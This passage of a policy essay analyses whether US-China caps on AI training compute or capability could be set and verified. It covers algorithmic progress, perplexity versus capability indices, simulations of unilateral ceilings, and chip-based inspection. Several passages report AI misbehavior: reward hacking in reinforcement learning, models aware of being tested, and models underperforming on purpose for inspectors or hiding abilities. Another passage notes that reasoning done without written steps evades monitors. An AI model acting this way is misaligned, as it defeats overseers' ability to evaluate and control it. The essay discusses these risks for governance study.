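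Access would widen for everyone else as well. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tracked the smallest model from a major developer that could reach a low score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Over about two years, the compute it needed fell 50-fold, from about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to 2.5 × 10²¹. Under the draft treaty, the earlier model would have needed approval and monitoring, but the later one would not.

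The leader can keep its secret methods under a common cap. Mertens and colleagues analyzed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 to separate the effects of compute, shared progress and each company's own methods. At the frontier, compute explained 80% to 90% of performance. Among smaller models, private methods mattered far more, and some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. Under a cap, every new model would be one of these smaller models. If two countries kept to 10²⁴ FLOP and one had methods ten times as efficient, the other would need 10²⁵ FLOP to match it. An inspector who counted only FLOP would miss this difference.

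The figure of 61 probably overstates how much two national programs would differ in efficiency. It comes from one test, which developers can train for, and it compares Microsoft with small developers. Microsoft's Phi models learned largely from synthetic data, and a count of their own training compute leaves out the compute used by larger models that may have produced that data. DeepSeek was only 2.3 times as efficient as the small developers. But even a much smaller difference would worry a rival that fears dominance, because the rival would have no way to measure it.

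### Improvements that a training limit misses

A developer can also improve a model without a large training run. Epoch AI cites one study in which post-training techniques, such as teaching a model to use tools, each usually improved a model as much as 5 to 30 times the training compute would. Another found that the first reasoning models gained about as much on hard science and mathematics questions as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute. A country could not simply multiply such figures together. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they had tested, the total gain was 7.9-fold rather than the 21.7-fold that the separate results predicted. Still, two or three such techniques could offset a few years of reductions in a compute cap.

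A model uses chips every time it reasons through an answer, so this kind of reasoning favors the country with more chips. A leader with nine times its rival's chips could let its models work nine times as long on each problem as the rival's, without enlarging its training runs. Reasoning is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming has fallen five- to tenfold a year.

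Distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, allows something similar. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability and took 3% of the compute to train. A treaty that counts only the compute used to train the smaller model would leave out the compute used to train the original. The United States could use Grok 4 and other models trained before the cap to teach smaller ones that comply with it, while China would have to rely on its own weaker models, open-weight models or answers stolen from stronger ones. The smaller model can't normally surpass the one it learns from, so distillation would reduce the compute needed for existing abilities rather than produce new ones.

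### When AI does the research

All these rates describe years in which people did nearly all the research. On November 5, 2026, the evaluation group METR published evidence that this has changed at Anthropic, where its staff spent 11 weeks between August and October studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), which summarizes the findings, Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80% of it. The speed-up could be from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method, and it is 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

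Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Secrecy like this makes a leader's progress hard for a rival to judge.

If the total pace has doubled but training compute is growing no faster, the pace of algorithmic progress must have more than doubled. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows 12-fold. At twice the pace, effective compute would grow 144-fold (12 × 12) a year. If training compute still grew only fourfold, efficiency would have to rise 36-fold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes a similar argument and estimates that algorithms are improving 2.5 to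 3 times as fast as before. That would turn a threefold annual gain into a 16- to 27-fold one. To hold effective compute still, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would then have to fall to 10²² in 17 to 20 months instead of more than four years. If the total pace has risen only 1.4 times, which is METR's lower figure, the annual efficiency gain in my example would be about eightfold and the cap would have to fall that far in 2.2 years.

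But Anthropic had no compute cap, and a company under one may not see the same speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If AI made researchers ten times as productive, progress would be ten times as fast with ten times the compute, but only 3.5 times as fast with the same compute. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of Anthropic's speed-up falls below half after accounting for growth in research compute.

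Tadepalli concludes that this favors rules restricting research compute. A limit on the size of each run does not restrict it, because a laboratory can run any number of small experiments within the limit. By the same formula, a country with nine times its rival's research compute and equally productive researchers would improve its software 2.7 times as fast. The leader's advantage in chips would thus give it an advantage in methods, even though both countries faced the same cap. Larsen and Dean's limit on the share of compute spent on capabilities research would slow both countries' progress in methods but leave the ratio between their rates of progress unchanged.

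### Lowering the threshold

The simplest remedy is a cap that falls on a fixed schedule, but the two sides would have to choose a rate. If they lowered the cap threefold a year while algorithms improved tenfold, the effective compute of the best legal model would still grow 3.3-fold each year. If the cap fell faster than algorithms improved, it would soon forbid useful models that posed no new danger. Basing the schedule on measured progress would avoid guessing in advance, but each government knows only its own laboratories' methods and would have a reason to understate their progress to keep the cap high.

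If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the cap could fall more slowly than these calculations suggest, because smaller runs benefit less from methods that depend on scale. They think total algorithmic progress since 2012 may have been only 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The effect would be modest at first, since most of the gains they found were already available at around 10²² FLOP.

A falling cap is not much worse for the leader than a fixed one, because the leader already has the best models and can keep running them. The follower loses the main attraction of a fixed cap, the chance to match those models as algorithms improve. If the cap fell exactly as fast as efficiency rose, China could never legally train a model equal to Grok 4. A falling cap is therefore better than a fixed one for a state that fears losing control of AI, but worse for a state that fears being dominated by the country with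 the old models.

The leader could offer to retire its old models, but *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains why the offer would be hard to believe. A top open model's files take up about a terabyte. Once other states know that a model exists, its owner may have no way to prove that it has deleted every copy.

### Restricting the research itself

Barnett, who works at MIRI and co-wrote the draft treaty, thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. The draft would ban work that advances toward superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. The second category includes better distributed training methods, which could let someone spread a forbidden run across many small clusters. Officials would check compliance by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers, among other means.

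Relatively few people can advance the frontier, which Barnett sees as an advantage for inspectors because other countries might notice if a government recruited many of these people into a secret program. But researchers could move to a country outside the agreement. States that keep inspectors out of military data centers would probably also keep them away from classified research, and even a government with no secret program would have to prove that it had none.

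The leader would give up more by accepting this ban than by accepting a falling threshold, since it would have to stop work in which its companies are ahead and let foreign officials question their staff. The rival would gain some assurance that no sudden advance was coming, but not equality, because the leader would still have all the methods it discovered before the ban. A Chinese negotiator might reasonably ask for those methods as part of the deal.

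Barnett also warns that a ban aimed at human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research. Running such a model might drive rapid progress without another large training run, and a few chips could be enough to run a copy. One response is to keep models from becoming good at AI research, which limits capability rather than compute. Anthropic has begun to try this alone. Yang (2026) reports in *Anthropic承认限制直接加速AI开发的能力*, an article for the Chinese technology site DoNews, that the company said in November it had held Claude Fable 5.2 to roughly the level of another of its models, Claude Opus 5.5, at improving language model designs and the low-level code that runs on AI chips. Yang notes that a company's announcement can't show whether such limits work or whether they slow the company's research as a whole.

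### Secrecy or openness

Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach by making all research public, so the leader would lose its advantage in methods. The rival could see how much capability the leader gets from each permitted run. The two governments could base their thresholds on the same evidence instead of on guesses about each other's secrets.

Critics of the plan believe that openness would speed up the algorithmic progress that makes a cap less effective. They argue that AI has advanced mainly because researchers shared their discoveries freely, and that governments should restrict who may learn new methods, much as they do with nuclear weapons design. In one version, only researchers with security clearances would have access, and American and Chinese officials would sit in each other's laboratories. The critics also fear that someone could publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce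 dangerous AI on ordinary hardware, which no limit on data centers would prevent.

Secrecy would probably slow algorithmic progress considerably without stopping it. The transformer, which accounts for most of the gain Gundlach and colleagues measured, came from a paper Google researchers published in 2017. But Mertens and colleagues found that companies' private methods contributed about as much as shared progress to the falling cost of small models.

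Supporters of openness answer that secrecy limited to two governments would leave both with the most dangerous methods. If officials in Washington and Beijing learned of an extremely efficient algorithm, each government could run it in secret and would suspect the other of doing so. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to judge whether a laboratory's work was safe. And if the United States kept its methods from China, Beijing would have more reason to spend heavily on its own research. Plan A combines publication with measures to slow research on algorithms.

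The policy that would reassure a rival again depends on what the rival fears. A follower that relies on copying would fall further behind if the leader kept its discoveries secret, even if the whole field moved more slowly. Publication would narrow the gap between the two countries, but it would also make each new method available to everyone else, including people with 16 uninspected chips. The governments would then have to lower their limits sooner, because methods would spread faster.

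### Review on a schedule

Governments may prefer to sign a fixed cap and agree to revise it later. Scher and colleagues allow for this because nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities. Of these remedies, agreeing to a later review reassures a rival least, because the leader gives up very little at signing and commits to very little.

The interval between reviews of the cap would have to match the pace of algorithmic progress. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute under a fixed cap triples between annual reviews. At the faster pace that Cotra infers from METR's findings, it would triple every four or five months, leaving diplomats little time to study the evidence and agree on a new number.

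The default if the two countries fail to agree also matters. If the old cap stays in force, either country can let it weaken by refusing to lower it, and a follower that is catching up with old American models would have good reason to refuse. If the cap falls automatically unless both countries vote to keep it, the leader can block any relief and preserve its advantage. As a compromise, the cap could fall modestly each year, with larger cuts only by agreement, though this would still somewhat favor the leader.

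### What delay does to the limit

Barnett's *The Closing Window* (August 2026) examines whether governments that reject limits today could still impose them later. Barnett classifies the developments that might remove that option by how easily governments could reverse them. He rates companies' political influence as reversible, the spread of chips into unknown hands as difficult to reverse, and both continued algorithmic progress and the creation of catastrophically dangerous models as "almost impossible" to reverse.

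These problems make one another worse. As algorithms improve, a dangerous training run needs fewer chips, so the chips inspectors missed become more useful. If more chips have been smuggled or moved into military sites by then, inspectors have to search more hiding places for smaller clusters. And if someone has already trained a dangerous model, governments have to control the chips that could run it as well as those that could train another. A model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a cluster of only a few.

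Suppose the United States and China wait three years before setting a cap that limits capability as tightly as 10²⁴ FLOP would today. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, they would have to set the cap at about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s could reach in less than a month. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, the cap would have to be 10²¹ FLOP, which the same chips could reach in under a day.

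Barnett's colleagues at MIRI have reason to stress urgency because they want a halt, and his range for past algorithmic progress, 3 to 60 times a year, leaves out the lowest estimates. But the lower estimates don't make waiting much safer. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that algorithmic progress depends on increasingly large training runs, an early cap would slow algorithmic progress as well as compute growth, while a later cap couldn't undo what developers had learned from larger runs in the meantime. Barnett recommends that governments start now with measures that cost little and keep the option open, because they may not be able to tell when that option is about to disappear.

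## Can a model's capability be capped directly?

A capability ceiling limits what a model can do, however much compute its developer used to build it. It would still apply after better algorithms had made a compute cap too loose. It would also cover reasoning training, which Epoch AI points out adds a different amount of capability per unit of compute than other kinds of training.

Anthropic gave a good example of the problem in December 2026. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often far less. That is under a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, a much less capable model from 2025. Some of the world's best models therefore fall below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in California's and New York's AI safety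 laws. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure in one training run, even if nothing else slowed its research.

A capability ceiling is harder to define than a compute cap because capability has no natural unit. Two states would need a measure, a test that gives accurate results, a maximum level, and someone with the authority to change that level. They would also have to fix the test conditions, since a model scores higher when it works longer on each question.

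### OpenAI's proposal

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But OpenAI did not say where that threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that ignored it.

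The education writer Stephen Downes dismissed the proposal in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh, but a limit with no number and no inspector would not reassure a rival state. The proposal is also addressed to companies. OpenAI wants common rules so that cautious laboratories don't fall behind, and says there was "a real competitive cost" when it paused work on its most capable models in September. A government that paused alone would have the same complaint.

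OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a four-word sentence and, before each word, assigns a probability to the word that actually comes next. If those probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely words. A better model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, known as the loss. In base 2, the first model has a loss of 2 and the better model has a loss of 1.

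A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in support of this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that a model's intelligence comes mostly from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that other techniques mainly harness it. If so, one number covers a wide range of abilities. According to 机器之心, Pachocki also values loss because it does not hit a maximum as ordinary tests do, and because developers can measure it before the riskier later stages of training.

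Loss is less helpful for choosing the level of a ceiling. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A negotiator could propose a loss of 0.7 as the ceiling, for example, but could not tell a president what a model at that level would do.

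### Anthropic's reply

On December 4 Anthropic published its own loss figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that loss describes a model only after pretraining, so it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks such as coding and is rewarded for success.

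The table gives some of the figures that 机器之心 reported. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The two companies measure loss on different text, so losses can be compared only within a company.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 0.876 | 137 |
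| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 (Anthropic) | 0.225 | 186.3 |

A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores are 22 points apart. The relationship between loss and scores has also changed. In an analysis that 机器之心 cites, METR found that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since early 2026, while improvement in its scores on Epoch's index has not sped up nearly as much.

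A limit on loss would still slow progress somewhat. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how fast open-weight reasoning models gain on Epoch's index when the underlying model's perplexity stays the same. They improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds elsewhere, a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of AI progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it does, particularly if developers under a cap put all their effort into the later stages of training. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic also warns that laboratories could use time spent waiting at a limit to find better training methods, and might then jump ahead as soon as the limit moved.

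Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily game the measure. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add other training objectives, or let the format of the test text drift from what the model has seen. Each would make the loss look worse without much harm to the finished product. Since customers don't pay for low loss, a bad figure would hardly hurt the developer. By contrast, a developer could look weak on a broad index of abilities only by selling a worse product or lying.

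Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to push laboratories toward smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. A badly designed reward can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what people want, and Anthropic runs thousands of training environments in which such mistakes could occur. In Anthropic's automated audits, misbehavior scores fell as the pretrained model got stronger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Four models from one company are weak evidence, as Kaplan acknowledges. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which may explain some of its good behavior.

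OpenAI still has a reason to worry about pretraining. It found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors will improve too. This part of the dispute matters mainly to someone who fears losing control of AI. A rival that fears dominance would be more troubled by the table, because the leader could gain 22 points with no change in the perplexity being capped.

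### Other yardsticks

Models eventually score near the maximum on ordinary tests. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%, and a cap based on MMLU could no longer distinguish between strong models.

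An index such as Epoch's avoids this by combining many tests and adding harder ones. It also measures the finished model, including any gains from reinforcement learning. Lifland and colleagues propose that the American government use such an index to adjust limits on companies' compute, preferably with some private tests to make cheating harder. But the size of a point depends on the index's statistical model, much as it does with IQ, so ten points near the top may not represent the same gain as ten points lower down. An overall score can also hide a dangerous specialty, since a model that is mediocre at most things but excellent at breaking into computers might stay under the cap.

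A list of forbidden abilities deals with that more directly. Some developers already specify capabilities they would consider intolerable without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make and use biological or nuclear weapons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices attempt the main steps of a simulated attack with and without a model, and evaluators measure how much the model helps.

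Such lists mostly concern misuse by individuals. A state that feared dominance would want a different list, covering abilities such as disabling military networks or designing weapons. A government would be least willing to give up these abilities and reluctant to let foreign inspectors measure them, since a thorough test would reveal much about how it might fight.

A fourth yardstick is how far AI automates AI research. Lifland and colleagues propose letting companies use a model for research only after a set period, perhaps nine months, has passed since it finished training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days, and the company has committed to 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran these rules through the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model. In that model, a 60-day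 wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

Lifland and colleagues would ideally limit risk itself. Independent assessors would judge each company's models, and the government might require that a company create less than a 1% existential risk each month. This would reward a company for choosing a safer method even if it was less efficient. But a company that stayed at the limit would create a risk of about 11% a year, even if the assessments were accurate. Nobody can measure such a probability, so the assessments would be subjective, and Lifland and colleagues concede that a malicious or incompetent government could abuse them. Two rival governments would have even more reason to dispute them.

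Under Kaplan's proposal, Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning, add an index of finished models, test whether models can evade monitoring, and track how much AI speeds up research and how many people remain involved. Together, these measures would detect more than any one number. A treaty based on them would need a rule for cases in which the measures conflict, as they do for GPT-4.5 and o3.

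### What could a rival check?

Perplexity is simple to test in principle. Chinese inspectors could bring unpublished text to an American laboratory, run it through the model and record the probabilities. A pretrained model that has not yet had reinforcement learning also seems less likely to recognize a test and underperform on purpose. But Mowshowitz notes that scores depend on the training data and on how a model divides text into tokens. Inspectors could correct for the tokens by calculating loss per character. Correcting for the data would be harder, since a model trained mainly on English will predict Chinese badly however capable it is.

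They would also need great precision. Anthropic's unreleased November model has a loss only 0.012 lower than Fable 5.2's, or about 1% lower perplexity, yet it scores 6.9 points higher. Even OpenAI's curve may not be precise enough. The company admits that it measured loss on a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artifact of the measurement.

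An index is less reliable when the developer is dishonest. Kaplan's argument that a low score is expensive assumes that customers and inspectors see the same model. If a developer could train a model to do badly only when inspectors tested it, the product would not suffer. Models that recognize tests make this easier, and they might hide an ability without being trained to.

Inspectors would also have to find every model worth testing. Anthropic has disclosed three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and uses the strongest internally. That model scores 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's index, which represents three or four months of progress if a point there is worth about as much as one on Epoch's index. OpenAI also has an unreleased model, with a loss of 0.732 against 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, its best public model. A rival that tested only public models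 would therefore underestimate the American lead.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access who could test these internal models. Beijing would have little reason to trust evaluators picked by American companies, and Washington would suspect Chinese ones of spying. Enforcing a waiting period before new models can be used for automated AI research would require even closer access, because a company could keep using its newest model for other work and auditors would have to tell the two apart. Lifland and colleagues say that enforcing their risk limit would also require auditors to work out which uses of a model count as automated AI research.

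### Who decides when the ceiling rises?

Plan A leaves the timing of each increase to bargaining between governments. The forum critic of the AI Futures Project's scenario calls a plan without a decision procedure only half a deal. The critic thinks agreements are meant to replace raw bargaining with something narrower and more predictable, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is supposed to do.

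The critic suspects that the omission is deliberate, because any procedure that suited Washington would tend to displease Beijing. A vote between two members can end in a tie. If other countries joined, one of them could cast the deciding vote, and neither great power would want to give up control of such a large decision. There is also no clear signal that a limit is about to fail. Radar can detect a nuclear launch, but to find out whether AI was becoming dangerous, governments would have to ask a panel of experts who often disagree.

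One of Plan A's authors replied that even a loose arrangement would improve on the status quo. The critic answered that the looseness would keep countries from signing, because they would be trading a diffuse risk from AI for the definite risk that a rival could cripple their economy.

The critic has the stronger argument about reassurance. A follower that accepts a ceiling wants to know that the leader can't raise it as soon as the leader's next model is ready. Requiring both countries to consent to each increase would give the follower that protection, but it would also let the follower block increases until it had caught up. The leader would probably refuse, or demand automatic increases once models passed agreed safety tests. The two sides would then argue about the tests instead, but they could at least do so before either had a model waiting for approval.

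### A ceiling for the leader alone

Without a deal, the leader could still adopt a ceiling on its own. Gan simulated several such rules for a leader whose rival trails by six months and keeps racing. Under the risk ceiling, the leader slows down just enough to keep the monthly danger from its own AI below a fixed level and moves the spare compute into safety research. Under the older-models rule, its researchers use models from a fixed number of months earlier. The third rule fixes the shares of compute for the whole period, with 5% for capabilities research, 25% for safety and the rest for customers.

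| Leader's rule | Global catastrophe risk | Part from the leader's AI | Part from the follower's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full-speed race) | 80% | 67% | 13% |
| Risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% |
| Research with older models | 87% | 51% | 36% |
| Fixed compute shares | 41% | 11% | 31% |

The parts do not always add up exactly because of rounding. If Gan ignores the follower, the first two rules lower the leader's own risk from 75% to 65% and 68%, respectively. Once the follower is racing, both rules make the world more dangerous than a race with no restraint.

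The reason is the timing of the delay. In the model, a full-speed race from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses every human scientist takes 18 months, and three-quarters of the leader's danger falls in the last three months. A risk ceiling hardly slows the leader until that stage, then keeps it there for longer while the follower draws close with equally powerful AI and less safety knowledge. At one point under the ceiling, the follower is only six weeks from catching up. The older-models rule works similarly.

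Fixed shares slow the leader from the beginning, so it spends more of the extra time at less dangerous levels and has learned more about safety by the time it reaches the most dangerous ones. Much of the benefit comes from the safety research. A leader that took the 25% for safety from its customers' share, without slowing its capabilities research, would reduce the global risk from 80% to 57%. But slowing too much raises the risk again. If capabilities research received only 0.85% of compute, with the same 25% for safety, the risk would be 67%, nearly all of it from the follower.

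These percentages are outputs of a scenario, not forecasts. Gan took the 75% figure from an AI Futures Project example and assumed how quickly safety research reduces risk. As with Gan's joint pauses, the results change if the follower's AI stays dangerous until the follower finishes too, with risks of 99% for a race, 99% for the risk ceiling, 97% for older models and 86% for fixed shares. The older-models rule then looks slightly better than a race, although fixed shares still do best.

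A joint ceiling would avoid the main problem because the follower would have to slow down too. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead allows. He proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate. A risk ceiling would be a poor signal of seriousness because it would barely slow the leader at first. By the time Beijing could see a difference, the two countries would be close together at the most dangerous stage.

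## Could each side catch a breach in time to respond?

A cap reassures a rival only if the rival could detect a breach and respond before losing its position. A breach that brings a decisive advantage in three months is far more dangerous than one that takes three years, even if inspectors are equally likely to find either.

Physical things are the easiest to detect. Inspectors can count chips, but it is harder to establish what the chips are doing, and harder still to judge what a model can do or what a research team has discovered. Scher and Thiergart rank the tasks in much the same way. They think inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras in declared data centers immediately, if governments let them in. Confirming that the chips were not training a forbidden model would mostly require tools that still need years of work. The science of evaluating AI is also immature,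 so even an authentic test result from a rival's model might not reveal the property that matters.

### Counting chips

AI chips come from a narrow supply chain, so most of them can be traced through records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify. Less is known about where the chips are, since the data centers in Epoch AI's catalog hold only about 15% of the total. But Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments with sales records and inspectors could do much better.

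Plan A, the proposed US-China deal that ends near a tie, is optimistic that each side could catch a breach in time to respond. According to Astral Codex Ten, it estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. It also calculates that a country that hid the other 1.5% and used it to develop military AI would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

Whether 1.5% is small depends on the cap. If China has two million H100-equivalents, 1.5% is 30,000 chips, which would hardly change the balance in AI workers. But at the speeds assumed earlier, 30,000 chips could complete two or three training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP a day, more than enough to break the run limit in the MIRI draft treaty. If the United States has nine times as many chips as China, its missing 1.5% would be 270,000, more than an eighth of China's entire stock, so the same margin of error would worry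 Beijing more than Washington.

The margin also matters more as technology improves. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into watching known chips, tracking new ones and finding undeclared ones. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as the compute needed for a breach falls. Astral Codex Ten similarly argues about Plan A that two countries that distrust each other can no longer rely on inspections once university-grade hardware can train a dangerous model.

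### Checking what the chips do

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assesses which kinds of agreement states could verify today and after five years of serious effort. It concludes that states cannot yet verify rules on computation in data centers, which would include a cap on training runs, but could after five years. They also cannot yet verify a system to detect and respond to AI emergencies, and might be able to after five years. Verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons would improve only from "very limited" to "limited", because the devices are mobile and armed forces do not want anyone to examine them. A state that fears dominance may care most about those weapons, but it will probably be able to check a cap on training long before it can check one on weapons.

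The assessment is fairly cautious in assuming that developers can spread one training run over many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly, and that a treaty might have to cover secret military work. The table combines the assessment's main approaches with those in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025).

| Approach | What it could reveal | How ready it is |
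|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and intelligence work | Large sites, power supplies, some undeclared activity | In use, and needs no permission |
| Interviews and whistleblower programs | Any breach that employees know about | Could start soon, but depends on how loyal or truthful employees are |
| Security features inside AI chips | Which code and data a chip used | Some leading chips have basic versions; new features would take several years to spread |
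| Devices attached outside the chips, such as network taps and power sensors | Whether data traffic or power use matches the declared work | Needs research, manufacturing and installation |
| A neutral data center that both sides guard | Results of tests on secret files, without the files themselves | Nobody has built one |

Several of these approaches could work together in what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. A data center would record every job its chips performed. Inspectors would check part of the record, for instance by rerunning a declared job and comparing the results, and then add up the hours the declared jobs took. If those hours accounted for nearly all the time the chips were running, too little would remain for a forbidden training run.

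An inspector who repeats a job needs the code and data, which are among a laboratory's most valuable secrets. Harack and colleagues propose to solve this problem with cryptographic commitments, which are short strings calculated from files. A string reveals nothing about the contents of its file, but it would no longer match if anyone altered the file. The data center would hand over these strings as it worked. Later it would take the files to the neutral data center, where the strings would prove that they were the originals. Software that both governments had approved would test the files and release only an answer, such as whether any training run had exceeded the cap.

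How soon this could work is uncertain. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused effort. Baker and colleagues warn that a determined state could probably get around such devices, and the features inside chips, until researchers solve a long list of problems. These views are compatible because building a sensor is much quicker than showing that a hostile government can't fool it. Much work remained this summer. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI, according to tomsmilton in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*.

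Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification that could each detect violations independently, so a cheater would have to evade all six. Three of the layers depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. These are the most available now, but they probably work less well in a country where the state can punish employees who talk. The paper covers only computing that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Three thousand H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about four days, so detecting violations at the scale the paper covers would not show that states could enforce a cap as low as the one in the MIRI draft.

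### Inspections that reveal too much

Better monitoring tools will not produce an agreement if inspections expose what a state needs to hide. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason states so seldom limit their weapons. In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other wants assurance that it has not. The transparency requirement is that monitoring must be good enough to make cheating unattractive. The security requirement is that it must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to use the information in an attack or an arms race. No agreement is possible if preventing cheating takes more monitoring than the security requirement allows.

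Without the security problem, the two states in this model could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because the state under suspicion could reveal enough to satisfy the other. Fear of cheating therefore cannot explain by itself why arms control is rare.

Iraq is their clearest example. It had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Many disputes were over Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which hid the weapons programs and guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, so he had good reason to keep inspectors away even with no weapons to hide. American officials took his refusals as evidence of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

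Inspectors learn much more from checking research than from counting chips, which reveals fairly little beyond the chips' number and location. A rival could still use a list of data centers to choose targets. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on making nuclear material, which takes place in a few large plants, with a ban on turning that material into weapons, which could happen at many military bases. Inspections would have to be far more intrusive to provide the same confidence in the second ban. By the same logic, a cap on chips should be easier to accept than a ban on certain research, because research takes up little space and happens alongside other secrets.

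Inspections would put different things at risk for each side. The leader has more unpublished methods, and if foreign inspectors learned them, its lead would shrink by more than the cap required. Political secrecy may matter more to China. According to Coe and Vaynman, inspections are riskier for a state that controls its press and the relevant sites than for one where civilian firms own the sites and journalists report freely. A Chinese refusal might therefore reflect fear for the regime, and Americans could misread it as they misread Iraq's.

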